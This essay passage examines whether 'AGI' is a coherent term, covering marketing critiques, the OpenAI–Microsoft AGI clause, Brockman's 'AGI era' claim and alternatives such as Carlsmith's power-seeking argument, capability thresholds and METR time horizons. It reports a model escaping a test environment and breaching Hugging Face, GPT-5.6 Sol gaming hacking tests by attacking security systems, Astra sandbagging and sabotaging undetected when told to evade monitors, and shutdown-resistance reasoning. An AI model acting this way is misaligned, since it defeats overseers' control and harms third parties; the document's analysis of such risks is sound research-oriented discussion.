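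The same promise can excuse present harms. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, dismissed worries about the energy that data centres use, saying that people are not organised to solve climate change and that AI has a better chance. In *The AGI Mythology* (2025), the AI Now Institute objects that technology companies once had to show how a product would solve a problem, but now promise AGI without explaining how it would do so. The institute also thinks that talk of a race to AGI gives governments an excuse to do nothing about current systems, because it implies that some company will build AGI even if another does not.

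Hanna and Bender say that promises of AGI helped motivate a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed in 2025. But the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, so if those promises influenced the House, they did not have the same effect on senators.

Finally, a vague goal can change. When Mark Zuckerberg announced in January 2024 that Meta would pursue AGI, he admitted that he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of it. On 5 January 2025, Altman told Bloomberg that AGI had become "a very sloppy term", as PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* reported. In an essay on his blog the same day, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI knew how to build AGI.

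People with no AI product to sell also shift between definitions. Salvaggio follows a conversation between the journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI. They began with a system that could do "basically anything" a person can do at a computer, but better. After several changes, they ended with systems that can replace people in mentally demanding jobs. Salvaggio points out that this description would cover an automated telephone switchboard.

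These examples show that grand promises attract money and attention, but they are weaker evidence that the term "AGI" is responsible. AI Now's historical comparison is the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the US government spent a billion dollars in the 1980s, hoping for new military capabilities. The initiative failed, and nobody had called its goal AGI. Some of Hanna and Bender's examples are also about "AI" rather than "AGI", such as California governor Gavin Newsom's hope that AI would help with traffic and homelessness.

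The critics can accept this, since they object mainly to the promise. Hanna and Bender think "AGI" now inspires the awe that "AI" did before marketers overused it. If they are right, companies will replace "AGI" too once it stops impressing people.

### The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

OpenAI is the best test of the critics' claim, because for several years its largest business contract depended on what counted as AGI.

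OpenAI's 2018 charter, which came before the contract, defined AGI in terms of outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. In the charter, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. Keeping that promise could put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, with $1 billion. OpenAI later said on its website that its non-profit's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and that Microsoft's licences covered only technology developed before then. The official purpose was to stop one company from controlling a technology meant for everyone. But the terms also gave the partners opposite interests in whether a model counted as AGI. If a new model could do most office work but often made mistakes, OpenAI could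 gain by calling it AGI and Microsoft could gain by denying it, even if they agreed about everything the model could do.

In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed on the $100 billion profit threshold. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year at the time, so the threshold put AGI a long way off, which suited Microsoft. It also tied AGI to profit rather than ability. Raising subscription prices might bring OpenAI closer to AGI even if its software stayed the same. A system that designed a new vaccine for a charity to give away would not, because it would earn OpenAI no profit.

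Hanna and Bender note that the profit figure was a much better-defined measure than the others. A lawyer could hardly have enforced the charter's definition. The profit figure solved this legal problem by measuring how much the machine could earn instead of its abilities.

The clause may also have affected OpenAI's research. According to Fortune (2025), Wired had reported that OpenAI debated internally whether to publish a paper on measuring AI progress, because the paper could complicate a later declaration of AGI. This is some of the strongest evidence for the critics. If a company has a financial interest in keeping a term vague, outsiders have reason to distrust its definitions, and they lose useful research if the company withholds its measurements.

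By August 2025 Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion, and Fortune reported that Microsoft was pushing to remove the clause and had considered walking away from the deal. On 28 October 2025 the companies announced a compromise. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify it. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI. OpenAI would continue to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI, so OpenAI still had a financial reason to want that verification. In the announcement, the companies did not explain who would sit on the panel or which definition of AGI it would use.

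The compromise lasted less than a year. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that a new agreement in 2026 replaced the AGI trigger with terms tied to fixed dates. The companies therefore no longer had to agree on whether a machine was generally intelligent.

This history supports the critics' view that AGI is too loosely defined to carry serious consequences. Two companies with excellent lawyers and direct access to the technology tried to determine when it had been achieved using a board's judgement, reportedly a profit figure, and then a panel of experts, before giving up. But the history does not fit the simplest version of the marketing thesis, that "AGI" is only a slogan, because Microsoft would then have had no reason to spend months trying to remove it from a contract. Microsoft evidently thought that OpenAI might build something,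 or at least declare something, that would cost it a great deal of money.

### Altman and Brockman in September 2026

On the first episode of the Sources podcast, on 1 September 2026, Altman called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", Information Age reports. He had made similar comments before. Besides the "sloppy term" remark, he had suggested on another podcast in late 2025 that AGI might already have "whooshed by", according to Windows Central.

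Two days later Brockman briefed reporters on GPT-6 Astra. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". A reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era." In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) quotes this exchange from The New Stack's report and concludes that Brockman was treating AGI as the marketing term it had become.

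While the contract's AGI clause was in force, a formal declaration could have started a dispute over billions of dollars. Once the clause was gone, Brockman, OpenAI's president, could welcome everyone to the AGI era without any legal effect. This fits the critics' theory, which predicts that a company will use the word more freely when doing so carries less legal and financial risk. But Astra was also much more capable than OpenAI's earlier models, so Brockman could have made the same remark because he believed it. Fortune (2026) reports that he had once expected AGI to come in one big moment, and now thought it had come in bits and pieces.

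OpenAI's executives also disagreed about how close AGI was. According to Huxiu, one expected it by the end of the year, another put progress at 80%, and Brockman gave the "spiritual" answer.

The launch materials did little to support the claim by OpenAI's own definition of AGI. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* notes that they left out GDPval, the company's benchmark of economically valuable work. Because the charter defines AGI in terms of such work, a strong GDPval result would have been more relevant than Astra's near-perfect scores in mathematics and puzzle games. The omission left readers unable to compare the claim with the charter, though it does not show that Astra would have done badly. Fortune also misstated the charter's standard as "all economically valuable work", a far higher bar than "most".

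Brockman also referred to a US government review of the model. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the review was voluntary and was not an official clearance, and that Europe had no check before release. So OpenAI could release what its president considered AGI without needing approval from anyone outside the company. The critics worry about this kind of escape from scrutiny.

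Several experts rejected the claim. Toby Walsh, the chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was very confident that people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson argued that nobody could establish that Astra was AGI, because no definition or measurement was stable enough to judge it by. Forrester reports that when Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to OpenAI, agreed that AGI had arrived, Marcus called it "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

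Forrester accuses the sceptics of changing the definition of AGI too. Marcus had helped to write *A Definition of AGI*, but after Astra came out he preferred a list of ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence. A sceptic may have good reasons to revise a definition, and Marcus was not selling a model. Still, the term is loose enough that people can deny AGI has arrived as easily as companies can announce it.

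Siegler doubts that the announcement was even good marketing. He jokes that OpenAI had nothing to lose by it, but argues that it would make people expect the world to change overnight, feed the public backlash against AI, and distract from real progress. He also asks why, if AGI is here, his computer still can't automatically get his mother home from the airport.

### The order to say "Super Intelligence"

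On 29 September 2026, a US executive order told federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence". The order, which the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) describes in *What's In A Name?*, did not change the legal definition of AI, so the grander name covers the same systems as before.

Bostrom and other researchers were already using "superintelligence" to mean a machine that greatly exceeds people in nearly every kind of thinking. Under the order, a program that sorts an agency's mail can also be called Super Intelligence. Researchers who warn that superintelligence might escape human control are talking about the first kind of machine, so their warning still has meaning, but the government's wording makes it easier to misunderstand. People who hear that a federal office has safely used Super Intelligence for years may conclude that the danger has passed.

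### Can a sales pitch have a meaning?

The critics are right that companies use "AGI" as marketing, but it doesn't follow that the term refers to nothing. A small drug company might raise money for twenty years by promising a cure for Alzheimer's disease and never produce one. Its executives might exaggerate every result, and the promise might be worth more to them than any drug they sell. But "a cure for Alzheimer's disease" would still mean something, and another company could find one.

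Critics can reply that the comparison is too generous. Doctors broadly agree on what a patient with Alzheimer's disease has lost, so regulators can require a trial that shows whether a drug restores it. They can't require a trial of AGI, because nobody agrees on what the trial should measure. This is a good reply, but it relies on the disagreement among definitions, not on the fact that companies profit from the term. Companies could still use the term to raise money if researchers had agreed on a precise definition, and the existing definitions would conflict even if nobody had ever made money from AGI.

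An idea's origin and the profit to be made from it both affect how much people should trust a particular claim about it. Policymakers who hear from an executive that AGI is two years away should look for evidence from outside the company, and should give the forecast less weight if the executive is raising money.

The term's appeal was not always commercial. Goertzel told Musser that during the lean years of the 1990s, a person who talked about building real thinking machines was treated as "a nutcase". The researchers who took up "AGI" in the early 2000s were a small group on the edge of the field, and the name was more likely to harm their careers than to make them rich. AI Now accepts that the term had a technical use first. By its account, OpenAI and other companies adopted it in the 2010s as shorthand for a machine that would rival human intelligence, and only later made it central to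 their marketing.

### Do warnings advertise the product?

AI executives regularly say that their technology could be catastrophic. A common reply to the marketing thesis is that companies would not frighten the public this way about something they were trying to sell.

AI Now answers that these warnings about human extinction are themselves a form of advertising. The institute thinks they make flawed systems look all-powerful, encourage more people to adopt them, and strengthen the idea that the United States must get ahead of China. It also says that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry.

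The day before Astra's launch, Altman told Axios (2026) that OpenAI had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon" and that the next generation would be "sobering for everybody". A regulator could take this as a warning and an investor as a sales forecast. The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI* notes that he was soon also encouraging people to start companies with AI. It says he is probably right on both counts, and that OpenAI needs people to believe both.

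A warning that costs a company nothing is weak evidence of sincerity. A chilli sauce company may print "Danger: extremely hot" on the bottle because it helps to sell the sauce. But if it withdraws the sauce from shops for a month to check the recipe, it loses sales, and customers have better reason to believe it is worried.

OpenAI has made sacrifices of this second kind. After one of its unreleased models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company slowed parts of its frontier research and delayed a major training run, as Altman explains in Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash*. It also slowed Astra's release to add safety testing, Fried reports, and limited the model's most powerful hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. Competitors were releasing models in the same week, so OpenAI could have lost customers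 by delaying.

Advertising is a poor explanation for the whole episode, because the breach really happened and another company was the victim. A critic could say that restricted access makes a product seem more desirable, or that OpenAI needed to look responsible after an embarrassing breach, and both motives may have played a part. The delays are evidence that OpenAI took particular dangers seriously, but not that AGI is a coherent idea, because people don't need a theory of general intelligence to worry about a program that breaks into other companies' computers.

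The advertising theory also does not easily explain warnings from people who have nothing to sell. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop. Companies may still benefit from their warnings, and AI Now mostly objects to the effects of such warnings, not the motives behind them. But its evidence for those effects is thin. To support its claim about the people most vocal about existential risk, it cites an article about why Hinton became afraid, which cannot show that his fear sped up the industry. Musk's decision to help fund OpenAI because he feared AGI is better evidence, but it is only one case. To show that warnings generally help the industry, researchers would need to compare the investment these warnings attract with the regulation and delay they cause.

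### A survey of AI researchers

If companies promote AGI mainly for commercial reasons, researchers with other interests might prefer a different goal. A survey of 475 AI researchers gives this idea some support. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published the results in a March 2025 report. According to Salvaggio, 77% of the respondents put AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of "the direct pursuit of AGI". In the same survey, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

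The 77% figure counts against the impression that the whole field is racing towards AGI by choice. But it comes from one society's survey, so it may not represent AI researchers in general, especially those at the companies trying to build AGI. The option was also easy to choose, since few people would openly oppose an acceptable balance of risks and benefits. Researchers could pick it because they think AGI is meaningless, too far away, or possible and very dangerous, so critics and safety researchers could give the same answer for opposite reasons.

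The other result is a forecast made before most of the progress described in the previous section, so the same people might answer differently now. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim that AGI has no meaning at all, because researchers who judged whether a method would lead to AGI must have had some idea of what the term meant. The survey cannot show whether they all had the same idea.

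## Can the danger be described without the idea of general intelligence?

Safety researchers can avoid many of the objections to "AGI" by not using the term. Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026) reports that Bengio, for example, plays down the idea of an AGI moment because AI has "jagged intelligence", meaning it is powerful at some things and weak at others. He thinks AI may already have dangerous capabilities, and he wants scientists to test for them.

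This reply works only if researchers can describe the dangerous systems without relying on the idea of general intelligence under another name. Some define these systems by their effects on the world, and others by the features that would produce those effects.

### Transformative AI

*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines transformative AI by its effects, as AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky chose this definition when Open Philanthropy, the foundation he helped run, was about to spend much more on reducing the risks of AI.

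He also gives a more detailed definition, which a system can meet in any of three ways. It could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then drives such a change. It could do the tasks that accounted for most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of its total wages, in 2016, at about the cost of employing people. Or it could be a technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons that drives the change directly.

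If the imagined machine that proves theorems but breaks the cups designed a cheap new source of energy that remade the world economy, it would be transformative, and nobody would need to decide whether its clumsiness stopped it from being AGI. Karnofsky intended the term "transformative" to include systems that lack many human abilities but have an enormous effect through a few areas, such as generating and testing scientific hypotheses. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that AI does not have to become superintelligent to be transformative or perilous.

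Tying the definition to the jobs of 2016 also avoids a problem with OpenAI's charter, because the share of that work a program can do stays the same when a society starts paying for new kinds of work.

If AI is defined by its effects, people can't apply the definition until those effects have happened. A laboratory couldn't use the description "a virus that causes a pandemic" to decide which of its samples to lock up. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith makes a similar objection, that forecasters are trying to predict a transformation of this size, so they need a description of its cause. The definition also doesn't single out danger, since a change as great as the industrial revolution might be mostly good. Muehlhauser (2019) admits in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* that most people who come across the definition misunderstand it.

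### Intelligence as success at achieving goals

Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell keep the word "intelligence" but give it a practical meaning. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom uses it to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding the means to an end. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell calls a machine intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. Both definitions are close to Legg and Hutter's but leave out the formula.

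These definitions explain why a capable machine with the wrong goal would be worse than an incompetent one. They also support the idea that agents with very different goals have reason to seek some of the same things, such as money, computing power and continued existence. Safety researchers call this instrumental convergence. In Russell's example, a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off.

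Neither the definitions nor the example requires g, the general factor in human test scores. But success at achieving goals depends on resources as well as ability. A billionaire may achieve more of her goals than her driver because she has more money. If a machine's success depends partly on which accounts and equipment people let it use, calling it more intelligent confuses its ability with its resources.

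Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses "intelligence" only as shorthand for a list of abilities such as planning, learning, communicating and remembering, and says he does not mean "achieving objectives" by it. Readers who dislike the word can substitute the list.

### Carlsmith's argument, premise by premise

Carlsmith describes the dangerous systems by three features.

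The systems of concern have advanced capability, meaning they outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. Many smaller programs working together could meet this condition.

They also engage in agentic planning, which means they use a model of the world to make and carry out plans to reach objectives. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo does this, unlike a thermostat.

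Finally, they have strategic awareness, meaning that their models of the world let them work out, roughly as well as a person could, what would follow from gaining more computing power or resisting a shutdown. AlphaGo lacks this awareness because its model covers only the Go board.

Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". His argument has six premises about the period up to 2070, and he gives each one a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

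| Premise | Probability | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | Progress in certain tasks, planning and awareness |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | Whether planning and awareness make systems more useful |
| It is much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | How well developers can control a system's objectives |
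| Some of them do seek power this way, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | The situations they meet in use |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | Whether people can correct the problem in time |
| This loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | A judgement about what matters |

Multiplying the six numbers gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in 2022.

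None of the premises refers to g or requires a machine that matches people at everything. Carlsmith says his standard is weaker than human-level AI, superintelligence or AGI. He also says people sometimes use "AGI" to mean little more than "the special sauce".

The argument still relies on some generality. Strategic awareness requires a broad model of the world, so a system that knew only about Go could not have it. But this is generality in the ordinary sense, which comes in degrees and is compatible even with LeCun's arguments. The second premise also depends on the kind of AI that companies want. Carlsmith points out that translating languages or classifying proteins may not require planning or strategic awareness. If developers built specialized systems, as Goldfeder and colleagues advise, he would have less reason to expect many APS systems.

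The last premise is a value judgement, but the argument can do without longtermism too. Critics of longtermism may not want to measure a disaster by humanity's lost potential over millions of years, yet they could still think it terrible for everyone alive to lose control of their lives permanently.

Carlsmith's terms also have problems. He admits that his standard for advanced capability is imprecise and that the tasks that bring power will change as society does. He knows of no good capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger, and he doubts that one exists. He also thinks muddled ideas about planning and agency are among the most likely reasons that arguments like his would mislead.

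So the argument replaces one disputed concept with several others, but researchers can investigate these separately. For example, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) discusses strategic awareness alongside the narrower claim that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. A system could have this knowledge and still be a poor planner.

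### Capability thresholds

AI companies have turned some of these concerns into capability thresholds, which are levels of a specific dangerous ability at which a developer promises extra safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. AGI appears in the document's opening statement of OpenAI's mission but not in any of the thresholds.

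Each kind of ability has a "High" and a "Critical" level. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a person with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a biological threat with laboratory equipment and no human intervention. OpenAI promises safeguards before it releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical one.

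OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, but at different levels. To meet one version of OpenAI's Critical threshold, AI must sustain for several months a pace that produces a new generation of models in "1/5th the wall-clock time" that equal progress took in 2024. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) gives Anthropic's threshold as "as much progress in one year as one would see in two years" without major help from AI. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of such acceleration.

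The forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* estimates that about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before OpenAI's threshold took effect. It also objects that OpenAI does not define a generation of models or say how long "several months" is.

These thresholds depend on values as much as definitions of AGI do. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks an ability only if the harm would also be new compared with what was possible before, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biased hiring software fails these tests, however many people it keeps out of work, because the harm is gradual and employers could discriminate without AI. OpenAI says its other safety work covers smaller harms, but its choice of what to track still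 favours the concerns of safety researchers over those of AI ethics critics.

But the values are easier to see here than in a definition of intelligence. Hardly anyone disputes that thousands of deaths are bad, and a critic can propose adding another harm without first arguing about what a mind is.

### Astra's "Critical" rating

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal.

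On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. After more testing, OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from twenty more recent ones in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

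Experts then gave Astra a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra built an attack that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user's account complete control.

OpenAI could reach its conclusion without deciding whether Astra was generally intelligent. Fried reports that two days later Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Their answer would not have changed how safe the browser was. Unlike Brockman's remark about AGI, the Critical rating led to delays, restricted access and extra monitoring.

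The example also shows why ability is only part of the danger. OpenAI gave its models impossible or very hard hacking tasks and left them a tempting way to cheat, by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, the less capable model, tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. On Carlsmith's account, both results matter, because the browser attack is evidence about what a system could do if it sought power, and this experiment is evidence about whether it would try.

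Applying the threshold still took judgement. In July, several safety experts told Fortune that the models that broke into Hugging Face seemed to have reached the Critical level already. OpenAI did not give any model that rating until September, and says that Astra had no part in the breach. Words such as "many" and "hardened" leave room for this kind of disagreement, as "most" does in OpenAI's definition of AGI. But the experts and OpenAI were at least arguing about the same ability. More evidence about the attacks could narrow their disagreement, whereas more evidence about the machine in the kitchen would not settle whether making coffee should count.

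A clear threshold doesn't guarantee that a company will act on it as people expect. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. After the breach, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs until 28 August, but it continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, ran the evaluation and judged its safeguards sufficient. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), it was also rewriting the framework by then. The critics' complaint that companies escape accountability therefore applies to thresholds as well as to AGI.

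### METR's time horizon

A threshold shows only whether an AI system is above or below it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has developed a measure of gradual progress called the time horizon. It is the length of task that an AI system completes at a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a human.

METR's Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed or estimated how long skilled people took to do them. They then ran AI models on the same tasks. Models nearly always succeeded at tasks that took people a few minutes and usually failed at those that took many hours, so the researchers fitted a smooth curve to each model's results:

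chance of success = σ(slope × (log₂ horizon − log₂ task length))

The function σ, also used in Epoch AI's index, converts any number into a share between 0 and 1. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of task length changes the number inside the brackets by the same amount, whether from one minute to two or from four hours to eight. When the task is as long as the horizon, that number is zero and the chance of success is 50%.

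Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6. Four hours is two doublings of one hour, so the model's chance of success on a one-hour task is σ(0.6 × 2) = σ(1.2), or 77%.

| Time a skilled person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 23% |
| 64 hours | 8% |

A model with a four-hour horizon may therefore finish a four-hour task in ten minutes. But it can't necessarily be trusted with a morning's work. An employer who wanted it to succeed 80% of the time should give it tasks of about 48 minutes.

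The best model in the 2025 paper, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. The horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 6 to 98 hours, because the model could do most of METR's tasks. Companies have since released much stronger models, so the estimate does not describe today's best systems.

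The forum post on OpenAI's threshold proposes using this measure instead. Developers would have to halt when an independent body found that a model's horizon had passed two months. Two months is about 330 working hours, so a model with a four-hour horizon would be a little more than six doublings from that limit.

Time horizons don't require a definition of AGI, but they apply only to the kind of task that researchers tested. A machine might have a horizon of weeks for mathematics and seconds for kitchen work. To average the two, researchers would again have to decide how much kitchen work matters.

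### General-purpose AI in law and official reports

Official texts mostly avoid the term "AGI" too. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs and dozens of governments support, is about "general-purpose AI", which can perform a wide variety of tasks. The European Union's AI Act uses the same term for models that show "significant generality", even if they don't reach human-level performance. According to the Act's introductory notes, a model with at least a billion parameters, trained in the usual way on a large amount of data, should count as general enough.

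The Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its strictest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company follows both laws, uses "systemic" for both the catastrophic risks in the Californian law and the systemic risks in the European one.

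A judge could apply these rules without hearing evidence about whether a machine was intelligent. The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft lacked that advantage. But the rules are easier to apply because they rely on computing power and revenue, which are only rough signs of the danger that worries lawmakers. If someone discovered a training method that needed a hundredth of the computing power, a very dangerous model could fall below both limits.

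### The intelligence explosion as automated AI research

Some safety arguments still seem to need a single scale of intelligence. The best known is the intelligence explosion, which the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could do the same.

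Good's definition covers every intellectual activity, but the argument only requires a machine to be good enough at AI research. A machine that was bad at poetry, diplomacy and making coffee could still begin the process. Aguirre warns about "smarter-than-human" AI throughout his essay, but he describes the turning point in this narrower way, expecting progress to run away once AI systems are as competent as human AI researchers "at doing AI research".

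The disagreement over the narrower version is about whether AI speeds up research faster than the research gets harder. Suppose the next generation of AI takes 12 months to develop, and each generation doubles the speed of research. If every generation requires the same amount of work, the following ones take 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on, and all of them arrive within 24 months, however many there are. If each generation requires twice as much work as the one before, every generation takes 12 months and there is no explosion. If each requires three times as much, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows down even though AI is doing more of the research.

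Which of these is closest to the truth depends on how quickly research gets harder and on how much of it AI can speed up. Faster programmers won't help much if experiments still have to wait for computer chips. None of this depends on whether human test scores have a common cause.

The restatement still requires some scale, because anyone who says that progress has doubled must be able to measure it. Anthropic ran into this problem with the threshold in its own policy, which originally referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Some readers were unsure whether this meant twice the progress or twice the productivity from each researcher, and Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in "aggregate AI capabilities". To add up different capabilities, a company has to decide how much each one counts, as Hendrycks and colleagues did when they gave ten abilities a weight of 10%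 each.

When a result is close to a threshold, a slightly different way of combining capabilities could put the same models on the other side of it. For example, METR reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with access to a private version, and calculated that the figures in it implied that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just below the threshold of 2, Zinner reports. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it was plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold, although it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not crossed it.

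On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen from current models. The company's safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, says this model had probably not met the threshold by itself. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, but that outsiders can't check the forecasts because Anthropic has not published enough of them.

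Waiting for better evidence also has a drawback, because the faster research has already happened by the time test results show that research has sped up. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had previously noticed such an acceleration only afterwards.

Measuring progress with an index does not require intelligence to be a single power. Governments measure inflation with price indices, though milk and rent have no common essence and statisticians disagree about how to weight them. The automated-research argument needs only such an index. But it doesn't establish Good's original conclusion, because rapid progress in AI research would not necessarily produce a machine that surpassed people at everything. Software experiments produce results quickly, while learning to run a hospital or win an election may take years of experience. Further evidence would be needed to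 show that the faster progress spread to the abilities on Carlsmith's list.

### "Smarter than humans" as a single quantity

Another common argument compares humans with chimpanzees. Humans are smarter, and the chimpanzees' future now depends on what humans decide. If humans build machines smarter than themselves, their own future may depend on the machines.

Carlsmith finds this suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much smarter than mice, yet they have never controlled the future of mice. Much of humanity's power comes from culture and technology that people have built up together, and a human with no education or tools might survive less well than a chimpanzee in many places. People will also decide a great deal about the machines they build, whereas chimpanzees did not design humans.

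He also argues that one thing can be smarter than another even if intelligence has many dimensions, just as a mansion can be better than a shack even though the quality of a house has many dimensions. This is a good reply for a machine that beats people at planning, learning, persuasion and everything else on the list. It does not help with a machine that, like current systems, is far better than people at some of these and far worse at others.

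When a machine's abilities are uneven, researchers can replace the general comparison with specific questions, such as whether it could escape the computer that confines it or hide its plans from the people and programs that monitor it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports some evidence on the second question. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. Without such instructions, it broke security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

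This restatement makes the argument easier to test but weaker. Aguirre writes that superhuman AI would be "inherently uncontrollable", because people could neither understand nor predict it. If a machine were better than people at everything, it would be reasonable to expect it to win every contest with them. But a machine that is better only at some things might hide its plans perfectly and still fail to escape. Safety researchers then have to say which contests they expect people to lose, and why losing those would be enough to put people in danger.

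### "AGI is not a milestone"

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people should discuss specific abilities instead of AGI, but they are much less worried about the results. *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), an essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, compares AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project's scientists could see that they had succeeded when the bomb exploded, and it affected the world immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI to have no such clear sign of success and no immediate effects. They say that businesses and governments will have no reason to act differently if a company announces that it has built AGI.

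They sort definitions of AGI into three kinds. Some are about a system's effect on the world, which they think nobody can test in a laboratory. Whether AI outperforms medical researchers, for instance, depends partly on whether society lets it experiment on patients. Others are about what happens inside the system, which is hard to observe. The rest are about behaviour, usually scores on benchmarks, which developers can raise without making the system useful. Their objection to the first kind also applies to Karnofsky's transformative AI, and the planning and awareness that Carlsmith describes are partly about what happens inside the system.

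Their economic argument is that new technology spreads slowly. Electricity and computers took decades to change the economy because companies had to develop products, train workers and reorganise their businesses. They expect the same of AI, however capable it becomes.

This is a reasonable argument about economic change, but it is less reassuring about misuse. A hospital may need ten years to reorganise its work around AI, but a criminal needs only a copy of a model and an unprotected target. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, so attackers won't necessarily gain more than defenders. But the outcome depends on who acts first, and ordinary companies that adopt AI slowly could stay exposed for longer.

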